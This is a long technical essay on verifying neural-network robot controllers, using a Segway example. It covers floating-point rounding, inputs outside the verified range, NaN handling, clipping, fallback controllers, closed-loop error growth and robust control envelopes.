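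Suppose somebody entered the Segway query, which searches for errors of at least 0.085001. A counterexample with an error of 0.08495 in ONNX Runtime would earn 10 points without overriding another verifier's unsat. A counterexample with an error of 0.0850011 would override it. This could happen even if the error in real arithmetic were only 0.0850009, and a theoretically sound verifier would then lose 150 points for a correct answer about the real-valued network. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that such borderline cases depend on how the reference program rounds, and describe the rule as a compromise.

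The competition therefore tests unsat answers against one deployment, but only when another verifier finds a counterexample. The rules don't require any evidence for an unsat answer, so a false one can go unnoticed. The winner in both years, α,β-CROWN, can run in either 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, and its developers make no claim about rounding in their description of it. ACT's developers, who also entered in 2026, compare sampled runs of a network with the computed bounds to detect mistakes in their verifier. Marabou, the verifier used for the Segway proof, isn't among the ranked tools in either year, so these two rounds provide no evidence about it.

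## Handling inputs outside the verified range

The York proof covers normalised inputs from 0 to 1, but nothing on the Segway keeps its sensor readings in that range. A kerb can tip the robot faster than expected, a loose wire can corrupt a reading, and a sensor driver can return NaN. The deployed controller will probably still send the motors a command, so the engineer has to decide what that command should be.

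### Refusal and extrapolation

In a process model, the channel's type determines whether the network can accept an input of 1.3. In the 2023 semantics of Attala and colleagues, for example, a process accepts only inputs of the channel's type. If the type contains only the numbers from 0 to 1, no event carries 1.3, so the network can't accept it. If the type contains all real numbers, the network accepts 1.3 and produces an output, but the proof doesn't cover that output.

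The York group has used both unbounded and bounded input types. In the Isabelle code Attala and colleagues published in 2025, the tilt-rate channel has the type *real*, so the model accepts any rate. For the Marabou step, they set the type Value to the range from 0 to 1 and refer to a "normalisation assumption". This assumption holds on a robot only if every normalised reading lies in that range, which depends on the sensors, not the network.

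Limiting Value would also cause problems inside the network, because the 2023 semantics uses the same type for the weights and the internal channels. The weight 1.22838 isn't between 0 and 1. With a tilt range of −30 to 30 degrees, the hidden neuron's output also exceeds 1 once a Segway that isn't rotating leans more than about 9.5 degrees in the positive direction. The neuron then couldn't send its result, and the network would deadlock. Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock (2024), in *Verifying System-Level Properties of Neural-Network Robotic Controllers*, argue that the network is total, meaning it has an output for every input, because each node's calculation is total. That argument fails if a node can't send its result, so only the two external input channels can safely have the narrower type.

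Rejecting inputs outside the verified range would be dangerous on the Segway, even though it would prevent the network from producing a bad output for them. In the parallel model in Attala's thesis, BalanceSTM sends the tilt to the network and waits for the result before it checks whether the tilt exceeds maxAngle. If the network rejected a large tilt, no result would arrive, and BalanceSTM would never reach the state that stops the motors. A robot that behaved like this model would keep its motors at their last speed while it fell over.

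A refinement check on the network alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because AnglePID would use the same channel type and refuse the same events. A deadlock check on the whole module could reveal it, but only if the sensor events have a wider type than the network's inputs.

Attala makes all connections to the robotic platform asynchronous and buffered, because control software can't block a physical robot. The deployed code reads whatever sensor value is in the buffer and calculates with it. An engineer who uses the narrow type therefore has to add something to the robot that keeps values outside that type from reaching the network.

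### The Segway network beyond its range

When a reading falls outside the verified range, the network's input depends on whether the normalisation function clips the reading to that range. The 2025 paper by Attala and colleagues doesn't mention clipping, but it refers readers to a draft report from the RoboSAPIENS project for the full set of rules, so an engineer should check the definition there or in the generated model. The proof covers only values between 0 and 1, which clipping doesn't change, so it can't show whether the function clips.

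Suppose there is no clipping, and the normalisation ranges are −30 to 30 degrees for tilt and −100 to 100 for motor commands. A tilt of 60 degrees without rotation normalises to (1.5, 0.5). The hidden neuron then outputs 2.0344 and the output neuron 1.4072, which denormalises to a motor command of 181.

A tilt of −42 degrees becomes (−0.2, 0.5). The hidden neuron's total is −0.0538, so both neurons output 0 and the command is −100 (full reverse).

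The table compares these cases with the old controller, again assuming that P = 0.9 and D = 0.1.

| Tilt x₁ | Rate x₂ | Network | Old controller | Command from the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.4072 | 1.40 | 181 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.1327 | 1.13 | 127 |
| −0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.13 | −100 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.8388 | 0.85 | 68 |

Above the range, the network follows the old controller remarkably well. Whenever the hidden neuron is off, the output neuron is off too, so the network computes

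y = max(0, 0.9147x₁ + 0.0989x₂ − 0.0144)

for all real inputs, not only those in the unit square. With a rate of 0.5, its error stays within 0.085 for every tilt from −0.15 to about 6.8. Below −0.15 the error grows without limit, because the old controller's output keeps falling while the network's stays at 0. No tolerance therefore works for all real inputs.

Attala and colleagues describe a neuron that drives a motor by multiplying a sensor voltage between 0 and 1 volt by 5 and adding 1 volt. If a faulty sensor delivered 1.3 volts, the computed motor voltage would be 7.5 volts, above the motor's maximum of 6. A larger network may extrapolate much worse, because some of its neurons may switch on only outside the training range, where no training example limits what they add to the output.

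BalanceSTM protects the Segway from some inputs outside the verified range. If maxAngle is 30 degrees or less, the motors stop whenever the tilt is outside that range, so the network's output doesn't matter. But BalanceSTM doesn't check the gyroscope. In the last row of the table, the Segway stands upright and the gyroscope reading is seven times the top of its range. The tilt command should be about −1.5, but the network outputs 68.

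### NaN and infinity at run time

A tilt reading of plus infinity gives an infinite command, and a reading of minus infinity gives full reverse. If the tilt is plus infinity and the rate is minus infinity, the hidden neuron adds infinities of opposite sign and gets NaN. A network pruned by setting weights to zero can produce NaN from a single infinite input, because zero times infinity is NaN.

The Isabelle definition of ReLU is simply max 0 x, which looks easy to copy into a program. But common versions of "max" treat NaN differently:

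| Code for ReLU | Result for NaN | Tilt command |
|---|---|---|
| C: fmaxf(0, x) | 0 | −100 |
| C++: std::max(0.0f, x) | 0 | −100 |
| C++: std::max(x, 0.0f) | NaN | NaN |
| Java: Math.max(0, x) | NaN | NaN |

In C++, `std::max` returns its first argument unless the second is larger. This comparison is always false when either argument is NaN, so the result then depends on the order of the arguments. A Java simulation and a C++ controller can therefore agree on every ordinary input but respond differently when a broken sensor produces NaN.

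A NaN command may be no safer than full reverse. BalanceSTM adds the NaN to its other results, so both motor commands become NaN. Motor drivers often need an integer, and the C standard doesn't define the result of converting NaN to an integer. Arm processors normally return 0, which would stop the motors. Intel processors return the most negative integer, which a driver that limits its commands to −100 would treat as full reverse.

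A NaN affects the Segway's tilt controller for only one cycle, because the controller has no memory. A controller that keeps a running total, a filter that averages old and new readings, or a recurrent network like the one in RAPTOR can store the NaN and use it again in the next cycle. One bad reading can then disable the controller until somebody resets it.

A similar failure reportedly occurred in October 2020 at Roborace, a competition for self-driving racing cars. A car from the team SIT Acronis Autonomous turned right as soon as it started and drove into a wall. A team member explained on Reddit that the steering signal had become NaN during an earlier initialisation lap, and the steering had locked fully to the right. The software later commanded a left turn, but the car didn't respond. This is one person's account rather than a formal investigation, and it doesn't mention a neural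 network. Still, it shows that a NaN can become an extreme command, and that the car can start moving long after the error occurred.

Tests can miss NaN as well. A program that compares two controllers usually updates the maximum difference when it finds a larger one. If one output is NaN, the difference is also NaN, the comparison is false, and the maximum doesn't change, so the test has to check for NaN separately.

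An engineer can model non-finite inputs by extending the channel type from the real numbers to include infinity, minus infinity and NaN. The model has to treat NaN as equal to itself, although floating-point code doesn't, because otherwise two processes couldn't synchronise on an event that carries it. The specification also needs an explicit response to NaN, because a tolerance such as "within 0.085 of NaN" has no meaning.

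### Clipping the inputs

The simplest response is to clip each normalised reading to the range from 0 to 1. Every finite or infinite reading then becomes a value that the proof covers, so for all real inputs

|N(clip(x)) − F(clip(x))| < 0.085001.

This bound compares the network with a version of AnglePID that also receives clipped inputs, but AnglePID itself doesn't clip. For a tilt of 1.5 and a rate of 0.5, the clipped network outputs 0.9498 and AnglePID outputs 1.4, a difference of 0.45. Someone has to decide whether clipped AnglePID is an acceptable specification. It probably is for the Segway, since the motors can't deliver more than full power, although the clipped network commands only 90% of that.

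Clipping also discards information. The controller receives the same lean angle whether the Segway leans by 31 degrees or by 60, and only the gyroscope reading shows whether the lean is getting worse.

In C, fminf and fmaxf ignore a NaN and return the other argument. As a result, fminf(1, fmaxf(0, x)) turns NaN into 0 and fmaxf(0, fminf(1, x)) turns it into 1, although the two expressions are equal for every real x. If the tilt sensor of an upright Segway fails and returns NaN, the first expression leads to a command of about −93 and the second to a command of about 90. The code should test for NaN before it clips, and the compiler's fast-math options should be off.

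An exported network may lack clipping that the training software performed. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used reinforcement learning library, has an optional component that normalises a network's inputs and clips them, by default to between −10 and 10. This component wraps the simulated environment, and the library saves its settings separately from the network, so exporting only the network loses both the normalisation and the clipping. The library's documentation also includes an example of exporting a network to ONNX, where the exported file omits the clipping of the network's outputs, according to a comment in the code. A robot that runs the file without restoring this output clipping can receive commands that never occurred in training.

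Missing settings are often easier to notice than missing clipping. *What exactly does input/output range parameter do in ANN structure?*, a question on the MathWorks user forum, describes a MATLAB network that outputs 0.1464 with its default range settings and 119.1379 when those settings are changed, with the same inputs, weights and biases. An error of that size shows up in the first test. Missing clipping has no effect until an input leaves the range, so the test set should include such inputs.

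The parameter file in Attala's thesis has no place for input ranges or clipping, but the 2025 models do include the ranges. An engineer who wants clipping should add it to the interpreter process and the robot's code, then test both with the same out-of-range values.

### Handing over to another controller

Instead of changing a bad reading, the software can keep it away from the network and let another controller respond. A guarded process can describe this. In CSP and Circus, a condition followed by & makes the behaviour after it available only if the condition is true, and □ offers a choice between behaviours. TILT and RATE are the verified ranges in physical units:

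```
GUARD = anewError?x → adiff?d → CHECK(x, d)

CHECK(x, d) =
    (x ∈ TILT ∧ d ∈ RATE) &
        netTilt!x → netRate!d → netOut?y → angleOutputE!y → GUARD
  □ ¬(x ∈ TILT ∧ d ∈ RATE) &
        angleOutputE!fallback(x, d) → GUARD
```

The network runs in parallel with GUARD and communicates with it on the three channels whose names begin with *net*. These channels are hidden from the rest of the software, so BalanceSTM still sends two inputs and receives one output. Since the second condition is the negation of the first, one is always true, and the process never gets stuck in CHECK.

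As with the motor-stop guard, the code should test whether the readings are inside the range, because a test for readings outside it would let a NaN through to the network.

For the Segway, the old controller, AnglePID, is an obvious fallback. If fallback(x, d) is AnglePID's formula with the same scaling, the combined controller stays within 0.085001 of AnglePID for every real input in exact arithmetic. This follows from the York proof inside the verified range, and outside it the combined controller is identical to AnglePID. The result is stronger than what clipping gives and doesn't require running Marabou again.

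AnglePID doesn't help with NaN, however, because its formula also returns NaN. Like the network, it uses corrupted readings as if they were correct. For the upright Segway with the faulty gyroscope, it commands 70 instead of 68. The fallback therefore needs a separate response to readings that can't be right, such as setting both motors to zero for one cycle, as BalanceSTM already does beyond maxAngle.

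Someone also has to maintain and test two controllers, and the command can jump when the software switches between them. The proof allows a jump of up to 0.085, or 17 on the scale of motor commands, although with P = 0.9 and D = 0.1 it would be at most about 3 on that scale. If a reading hovers around the limit, the software may switch controllers every cycle. Engineers often prevent this by returning to the network only after the readings have been in range for a while. Whether the robot stays upright after the switch depends on its physics and needs a separate analysis.

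Many robots already have a conventional controller that is suitable as a fallback. Attala and colleagues note that many robotic systems use neural networks for specific tasks and conventional controllers for safety-critical operations. A fallback is harder to find when engineers chose a network because no conventional controller worked well enough.

The fallback must not have the same fault that triggers it. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to software reused from Ariane 4. The program converted a 64-bit floating-point number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the number was too large and the conversion failed.

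The developers had protected some conversions against this error but left this one unprotected. They had reasoned that the remaining values were physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was true of Ariane 4, so they were relying on a range justified for a different vehicle. A neural controller can fail in the same way if a company moves it to a faster robot and still relies on the old proof.

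The response to the error made matters worse. The navigation computer shut itself down, even though the calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. Its designers had intended the shutdown, assuming that an error meant faulty hardware and that the backup would take over. But the backup ran the same software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. For a robot, running a second copy of the same network on a second processor protects against a broken processor but not against an input outside the verified range.

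### Holding the last value or widening the range

The software can handle an isolated bad reading well by ignoring it and using the previous one. The upright Segway with the faulty gyroscope would then get its usual command of −1.5 instead of 68.

The held reading becomes less accurate with every cycle. Suppose the control cycle takes 5 milliseconds and the Segway can tilt by up to 100 degrees per second. The tilt can then change by up to 0.5 degrees per cycle, which shifts the network's output by up to 0.0076. After 12 cycles, or 60 milliseconds, the error could exceed the whole tolerance of 0.085. The software therefore needs a limit on how long it holds a value and a response for when that limit is reached. It also needs a sensible initial value, because the first cycle has no previous reading.

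Holding a value gives the controller memory, which the York conformance theorem doesn't cover. The theorem still applies to the network itself, but the surrounding process needs a separate proof of correctness.

An engineer can also repeat the proof for a wider range, as long as that range is bounded. If each of the Segway's inputs ranged from −0.5 to 1.5 and the cells kept the same width, Marabou would have to check 40,000 cells instead of 10,000. For the quadcopter network with 15 inputs, doubling every range would multiply the number of cells by 32,768.

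For the Segway, this wider proof would fail because the network's error exceeds 0.085 for strongly negative tilts. The engineer can fix this by clipping the outputs of both controllers to the range from 0 to 1 before comparing them. With P = 0.9 and D = 0.1, the clipped outputs differ by at most about 0.025, even if one input is far outside its range, as long as the other input stays within its own. The clipping has to come before BalanceSTM adds the results of the speed and rotation controllers, because clipping only the final motor command wouldn't give the same bound.

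Sometimes the engineer can choose a verified range that contains every possible sensor reading. For example, a sensor that outputs a 16-bit integer has only 65,536 possible readings, none of them NaN. If the normalisation maps the smallest to 0 and the largest to 1, they all lie within a verified range of 0 to 1. However, ordinary readings may then occupy only a small part of that range, which can make training harder.

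The next table shows what each response would do with the faulty gyroscope reading on the upright Segway, where the correct command is about −1.5.

| Response | Tilt command | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 68 | the York proof doesn't apply |
| Clip the reading | 8 | all readings beyond the limit look the same |
| Hand over to AnglePID | 70 | two controllers to maintain, and possible jumps |
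| Hold the last reading | −1.5 | the reading goes stale, and the controller needs memory |
| Set the command to zero | 0 | no correction of the tilt in that cycle |
| Widen the verified range | 68 | more cells to check, and NaN still needs its own response |

Holding the last reading looks best here because the gyroscope is wrong. If the robot really were rotating that fast, holding the last reading would hide an emergency, and AnglePID would respond better. The software can't always tell from a single reading whether the gyroscope is wrong. For the Segway, a reasonable design would hold the last good reading for a few cycles, then clip finite readings and stop the motors if the sensor keeps returning NaN.

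### Monitoring the operating range

The software should record when it handles an out-of-range input, whichever response the engineer chooses. Clipping in particular can hide a fault for months, because the robot keeps moving and nobody sees the original reading. A counter of out-of-range readings requires very little computation and shows whether the verified range fits the way people use the robot.

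The aviation regulator EASA recommends this kind of monitoring in its concept paper on machine learning, a non-binding guidance document whose second issue appeared in March 2024. EASA asks developers to define an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which the machine-learning component should work as intended. The system should then monitor whether its inputs stay within the specified limits, in both range and distribution, and whether its outputs stay within their own limits.

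For the Segway, the monitor only needs to check the tilt and the rate separately, because the York proof is meant to cover the whole unit square. If the proof covered only certain combinations, such as small tilts with high rates, the monitor would have to check the combination too. The monitor should use the same limits as the proof, preferably from the same file, and apply them to the numbers the network receives.

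Monitoring the distribution is harder, but it can catch faults that a range check misses. Suppose a new gyroscope driver delivers degrees per second instead of radians per second, which makes every rate about 57 times too large. True rates below 1.7% of the maximum would still produce readings in range, so the readings from a Segway standing almost still would pass the check. A monitor that compares the average size of recent readings with the training data could detect the change. But it needs many readings to do so, and the Segway may fall over before the monitor has collected them.

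## Following the error through the control loop

Every tolerance so far applies to a single control cycle. If the old tilt controller and its replacement receive the same readings, their outputs differ by at most 0.0850016 in binary32, or 0.0931 in 8-bit integers. A rider can't tell from either bound whether the Segway will stay upright, because a small error in one command changes the robot's tilt, which changes the next reading and therefore the next command. Depending on the physics, the difference can fade, settle at some value, or grow until the robot falls over.

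### A loop with one number

The York model contains no physics, so all the constants in this example are invented. Suppose a toy Segway's tilt s grows by 10% per cycle if nothing corrects it, and a command u adds 0.1u:

next s = 1.1s + 0.1u.

The old controller commands u = −2s. This gives next s = 0.9s, so the tilt shrinks by 10% per cycle. The new controller commands −2s + e, where e is its error in that cycle. Now run both controllers from the same starting position and let x be the difference between the two tilts. Subtracting one equation from the other gives x' = 0.9x + 0.1e, where x' is the difference one cycle later. The general form is

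x' = r·x + b·e.

Each error enters the loop multiplied by b, and every later cycle multiplies it by r. After n cycles,

xₙ = b(eₙ₋₁ + r·eₙ₋₂ + … + rⁿ⁻¹·e₀).

If no single error is larger than e in size, then |xₙ| ≤ |b|·e·(1 + |r| + … + |r|ⁿ⁻¹). When |r| is below 1, the sum in brackets never exceeds 1/(1 − |r|), so the offset stays within

|b|·e / (1 − |r|)

however long the robot runs. With r = 0.9 and b = 0.1, this is simply e.

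If |r| is 1, the offset can grow by |b|·e each cycle, and if |r| is above 1, it can grow exponentially. The toy Segway has r = 1.1 if its controller doesn't react to the tilt. A constant error e then produces an offset of e(1.1ⁿ − 1) after n cycles. The table compares the two loops for three illustrative errors.

| Error per cycle | Roughly the size of | Largest offset with r = 0.9 | Cycles until the offset reaches 0.5 with r = 1.1 |
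|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | binary32 rounding | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 145 |
| 0.01 | 8-bit quantisation | 0.01 | 42 |
| 0.085 | the York tolerance | 0.085 | 21 |

With 5-millisecond cycles, 145 cycles take about 0.7 seconds. Switching from 8-bit integers to binary32 makes the error 20,000 times smaller but delays the fall by only half a second. More precise arithmetic therefore can't prevent the fall if the loop is unstable. In a stable loop, binary32 rounding hardly matters unless r is extremely close to 1.

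The bound assumes that every error pushes in the worst direction. Rounding errors rarely do that, because their signs vary from one input to the next. The difference between the network and the old controller is more systematic. For an upright, motionless Segway, the network outputs 0.4925 instead of 0.5 in every cycle, so the toy Segway would settle at a constant lean of 0.0075.

A real Segway has at least two changing quantities, the tilt and its rate, so r becomes a matrix. It isn't enough to look at how fast each quantity shrinks by itself. Suppose two offsets follow

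x₂' = 0.9x₂ + 0.1e and x₁' = 0.9x₁ + x₂.

Then x₂ stays within e, but x₁ can reach 10e. For an error of 0.085 per cycle, that is 0.85.

The recursion also requires the per-cycle bound to hold in every cycle, but the York group proved that bound only for inputs in the verified range. The engineer therefore has to show that the robot, including its accumulated offset, never leaves the range. This is usually done by induction, showing that if the robot is in the range now, it will still be there one cycle later.

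Daggitt (2026), a developer of the specification language Vehicle, gives an example in which a network with two inputs, x and y, has to keep a vehicle on the road. Both inputs are between −3.25 and 3.25. A verifier shows that the output plus 2x − y is always strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. Together with a model of the world, this is enough to prove by induction that the vehicle stays on the road for any sequence of valid observations. The verified property has the same form as the York one, since both keep the network's output within a fixed distance of a linear formula, which here is y − 2x. A safety proof can therefore combine a result like the Segway's with a model of how the Segway moves.

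### Thresholds

BalanceSTM stops the motors when the measured tilt exceeds maxAngle in either direction. The network's error can't affect this test in the same cycle, but it changes the motor commands, and these change the tilt used in the next test.

The toy Segway shows how much this can matter. Suppose its motors accept only commands between −0.5 and 0.5. At a tilt of 0.5, full power exactly cancels the 0.05 that the tilt would otherwise gain in the next cycle, so the robot can't recover from a larger tilt. To be safe, an engineer might stop the motors when the tilt exceeds 0.4.

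Suppose one toy robot leans by 0.399 and another by 0.401. The first robot's motors run at full power, and ten cycles later it leans by 0.238. The second robot's motors stop, and its tilt grows by 10% per cycle until it reaches 1.04, so it has fallen over. The difference between their tilts has grown from 0.002 to 0.8. The bound for the stable loop no longer applies because the two robots are no longer running the same loop.

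Even an error of 5 × 10⁻⁷ could have this effect if the tilt came close enough to 0.4, but that would be very unlikely. An offset of 0.085 is more likely to have it because it covers more than a fifth of the distance between upright and the limit. To rule the problem out, the engineer has to show that the robot with the old controller never comes closer to the limit than the largest possible offset.

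The motor limit also stops the correction from increasing once the tilt exceeds 0.25, because the toy controller is already commanding full power. If two robots both lean further than this, the difference between them grows by 10% per cycle, even though both controllers are working as designed. A value of r measured near the upright position therefore doesn't hold for large tilts.

### Which York properties change

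The process-algebra model doesn't include physics, so it can't show a small error pushing the tilt past the limit. It does show which properties of the software still hold when the network replaces the old controller.

| Property of the Segway software | With the old controller | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| P is the only nonzero constant and the tilt is within the limits: both motor speeds equal P × tilt | exact | approximate |
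| The tilt is beyond the limits: both motor speeds are zero | exact | exact |
| The tilt controller accepts both inputs and then offers one output | always | always |
| The Segway stays upright | outside the model | outside the model |

In the first row, Attala and colleagues have to accept a tolerance that lets the network version's commands differ from the old controller's by up to 17, if commands range from −100 to 100. If the old controller would set both speeds to 10, the network version may set them anywhere between −7 and 27, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the wheels turn in the right direction.

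In this property, D is zero, so the old controller's output doesn't depend on the rate of tilt, but the network's does. For a normalised tilt of 0 and a rate of 1, the network outputs 0.0846 where the old controller would output 0. The difference is just inside the tolerance of 0.085, and the York group may have chosen that figure for this reason. With D = 0, the network conforms within that tolerance only if P is between about 0.914 and 0.985 in normalised units.

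The order of events doesn't depend on the value the network outputs. The York contract for one cycle requires a tilt, then a rate, then an output, and only the number in the output event has a tolerance. In the state machine that Attala describes, the next step depends on cycle counters, flags that record which controllers have already responded, and the measured tilt, but not on the tilt controller's output. BalanceSTM calls the same two operations to set the motor speeds whatever the outcome of the motor-stop test, but passes zeros when the motors must stop.

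This is easy to check for other robots by searching the conditions of every state machine for the network's output variable. If a condition uses that variable, for example to sound an alarm when the command exceeds 90, an arbitrarily small error can add or remove an event, which conformance within ε doesn't allow.

### Safety proofs that include the error

Engineers faced the same problem with conventional controllers. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) presents a method that generates controllers automatically and accounts for finite-precision arithmetic and time discretisation when it checks the closed loop.

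*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) is probably the most complete treatment for neural controllers. It uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for proofs about systems that combine programs with differential equations. The proof begins with a control envelope, the set of commands a controller may choose in each state. If every permitted command keeps the system safe, any controller that stays inside the envelope is safe for unlimited time.

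Their introductory example, a loop with r = 1, is a robot that drives towards a wall. It is at distance p from the wall and chooses a velocity v once per control cycle of length T. If the robot can't reverse, an obvious envelope is v ≥ 0 and p − T·v ≥ 0. This is safe in real arithmetic. But when the robot touches the wall, the only permitted velocity is 0, and any forward error causes a collision. Braking earlier only postpones the collision, because the robot can creep forward a little in every cycle and can never back up. With an error of a millionth of a metre per second, a robot that has stopped one metre from the wall could hit it after about twelve days.

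Teuber and colleagues describe a game between two players, Demon and Angel. Demon chooses the commands, and Angel chooses the environment's behaviour and the errors, which can't exceed a fixed size. An envelope is robust if Demon can always keep the system safe, whatever Angel does. The envelope that allows only forward motion isn't robust, however small the errors are. If the robot can also reverse, the envelope is robust for errors of up to half the maximum speed.

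A robust envelope contains at least one good command for every state, but a particular controller f might still choose a bad one. For the robot that can reverse, the remaining condition is

p − T·(f(p) + error) ≥ 0

for every p ≥ 0 and every error up to the bound. This is a statement about one evaluation of f in real arithmetic, so existing verifiers can check it.

For an example controller given by a short formula, with a top speed of 10 and walls 100 apart, the group proved that errors of up to 0.25 in both the measured position and the velocity never cause a collision. They used this result to choose the number format. A 32-bit fixed-point version of the controller has a rounding error of at most 5.37 × 10⁻⁶ and takes 68 clock cycles. Since errors of up to 0.25 are safe, a version with at most 17 bits is also safe, and it takes 30 cycles. The York group fixed ε and then proved conformance,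 whereas this group derived the allowable error from the physics.

Teuber and colleagues also applied the method to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front, and to two networks from VCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. The table gives the time needed to verify each network and how many bits are enough if all its numbers have the same length.

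| Network | Without errors | With errors | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| cruise control, continuous acceleration | 2 min | 9.3 min | 32 |
| cruise control, three possible accelerations | 59 s | 1 min | 32 |
| VCAS, current advice "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 42 |
| VCAS, current advice "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 42 |

The continuous cruise control network, with 256 ReLU neurons and over 12,000 parameters, is much larger than the quadcopter network of Hegre and colleagues. Including the errors slowed verification by at most a factor of about five. Generating the fixed-point code took another one and a half to two hours per network.

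The most useful finding is that the envelope for continuous cruise control, which earlier work had proved safe, wasn't robust. It permitted situations in which only maximum braking, executed exactly, would prevent a crash. The group had to change the envelope before they could prove anything about the network with errors.

The toy Segway has the same weakness. In real arithmetic, it can stay at a tilt of 0.5 forever at exactly full power. If the command is too weak by 5 × 10⁻⁷, the tilt rises just above 0.5 and the robot eventually falls. A margin solves the problem here, unlike for the robot at the wall. From a tilt of 0.4, full power brings the tilt down to 0.39, and a command error of e adds at most 0.1e, so the tilt never exceeds 0.4 as long as e is at most 0.1. Both 0.085 and the 0.0931 of the 8-bit network are below this limit, so the toy Segway would stay upright with either network.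 Drawing the same conclusion about the real Segway would require its physical constants.

The approach needs an envelope that somebody has already proved safe, and a failed robustness check may be due to a weak proof rather than a bad envelope. The group used an existing verifier designed for real-valued networks, so the doubts about a verifier's own rounding remain. According to Teuber and colleagues, an earlier method by Thevendhriya, Ghosh and Lohar also accounts for rounding errors in a closed-loop analysis, but only for a limited time.

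### Aircraft that turn into danger

The ACAS Xu networks, on which Debbas and colleagues tested their error bounds, come from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most research on them checks properties of a single evaluation, such as that the network commands a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked instead whether the aircraft avoid each other.

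The prototype has 45 of these networks. Once per second, one of them selects a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow each command at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. They also rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. Unlike 8-bit quantisation, this leaves the numbers inside the network unchanged.

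With rounded inputs, the controller behaves like a large lookup table, so one can find out what it does by running it. Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions, defined as states in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. They divided these states into 1,267,200 small sets. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier and ran the networks to see which of those positions would have led to the required command. They repeated this until no positions were left or the aircraft were so far apart that the encounter was only beginning.

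The search found collisions within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding the inputs, and the original system also failed. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. In another, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, when the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision. The jump occurs at a threshold in the calculation of the inputs, so a proof about the network alone can't reveal it.

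They did prove that, under the same assumptions, the system with rounded inputs never causes a collision if the aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and a finer grid led to a real collision at 964.1 feet per second. Random simulation would probably have missed this case. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, simulations averaged 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million encounters, and none of the collisions in 150 million encounters involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second.

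The safety result applies only to an aircraft that also rounds its inputs to the grid, and only to collisions at the one-second checks. But it already accounts for the networks' rounding errors, provided the aircraft runs the same code on the same kind of processor, because Bak and Tran ran the networks instead of reasoning about their weights. The method works only for systems with few inputs. A Segway would be a good candidate, but its designers would first need a model of its motion.

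Later work has produced proofs for related systems, but not for the whole prototype. Teuber and colleagues took their two networks from VCAS, a vertical counterpart of ACAS Xu, and report that the full set of VCAS networks is unsafe even in real arithmetic.

### What each kind of model leaves out

Teuber and colleagues use a hybrid-system model that, unlike the York model, represents how far the robot moves during a cycle, how a command changes its speed, and what happens if the next command comes late.

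However, these hybrid models simplify the software. Teuber and colleagues describe each cycle as a control step followed by a period of motion. Their model has no separate components that exchange messages, so it can't reveal the errors that the York model is designed to check for, such as BalanceSTM waiting for a result that never arrives or two controllers communicating in the wrong order. Bak and Tran assume that every command takes effect immediately.

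In both kinds of model, a controller can satisfy a safety property by getting stuck. In differential dynamic logic, a safety property must hold after every possible run of the program. A stuck controller has no further runs, so it satisfies every such property, as Stop does in CSP when only traces count. CSP addresses this by adding refusals. Teuber and colleagues add a robustness check, which requires a permitted command in every state that the system can reach.

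The two approaches would work well together for the Segway. The York theorem shows that the software delivers one tilt command per cycle, within a known distance of a simple linear formula. A hybrid model could use that formula as its controller and allow an error of up to that distance in every cycle. Somebody would still have to measure the Segway's mass, motor response and control period, and then prove that the old controller has enough margin to tolerate the error.
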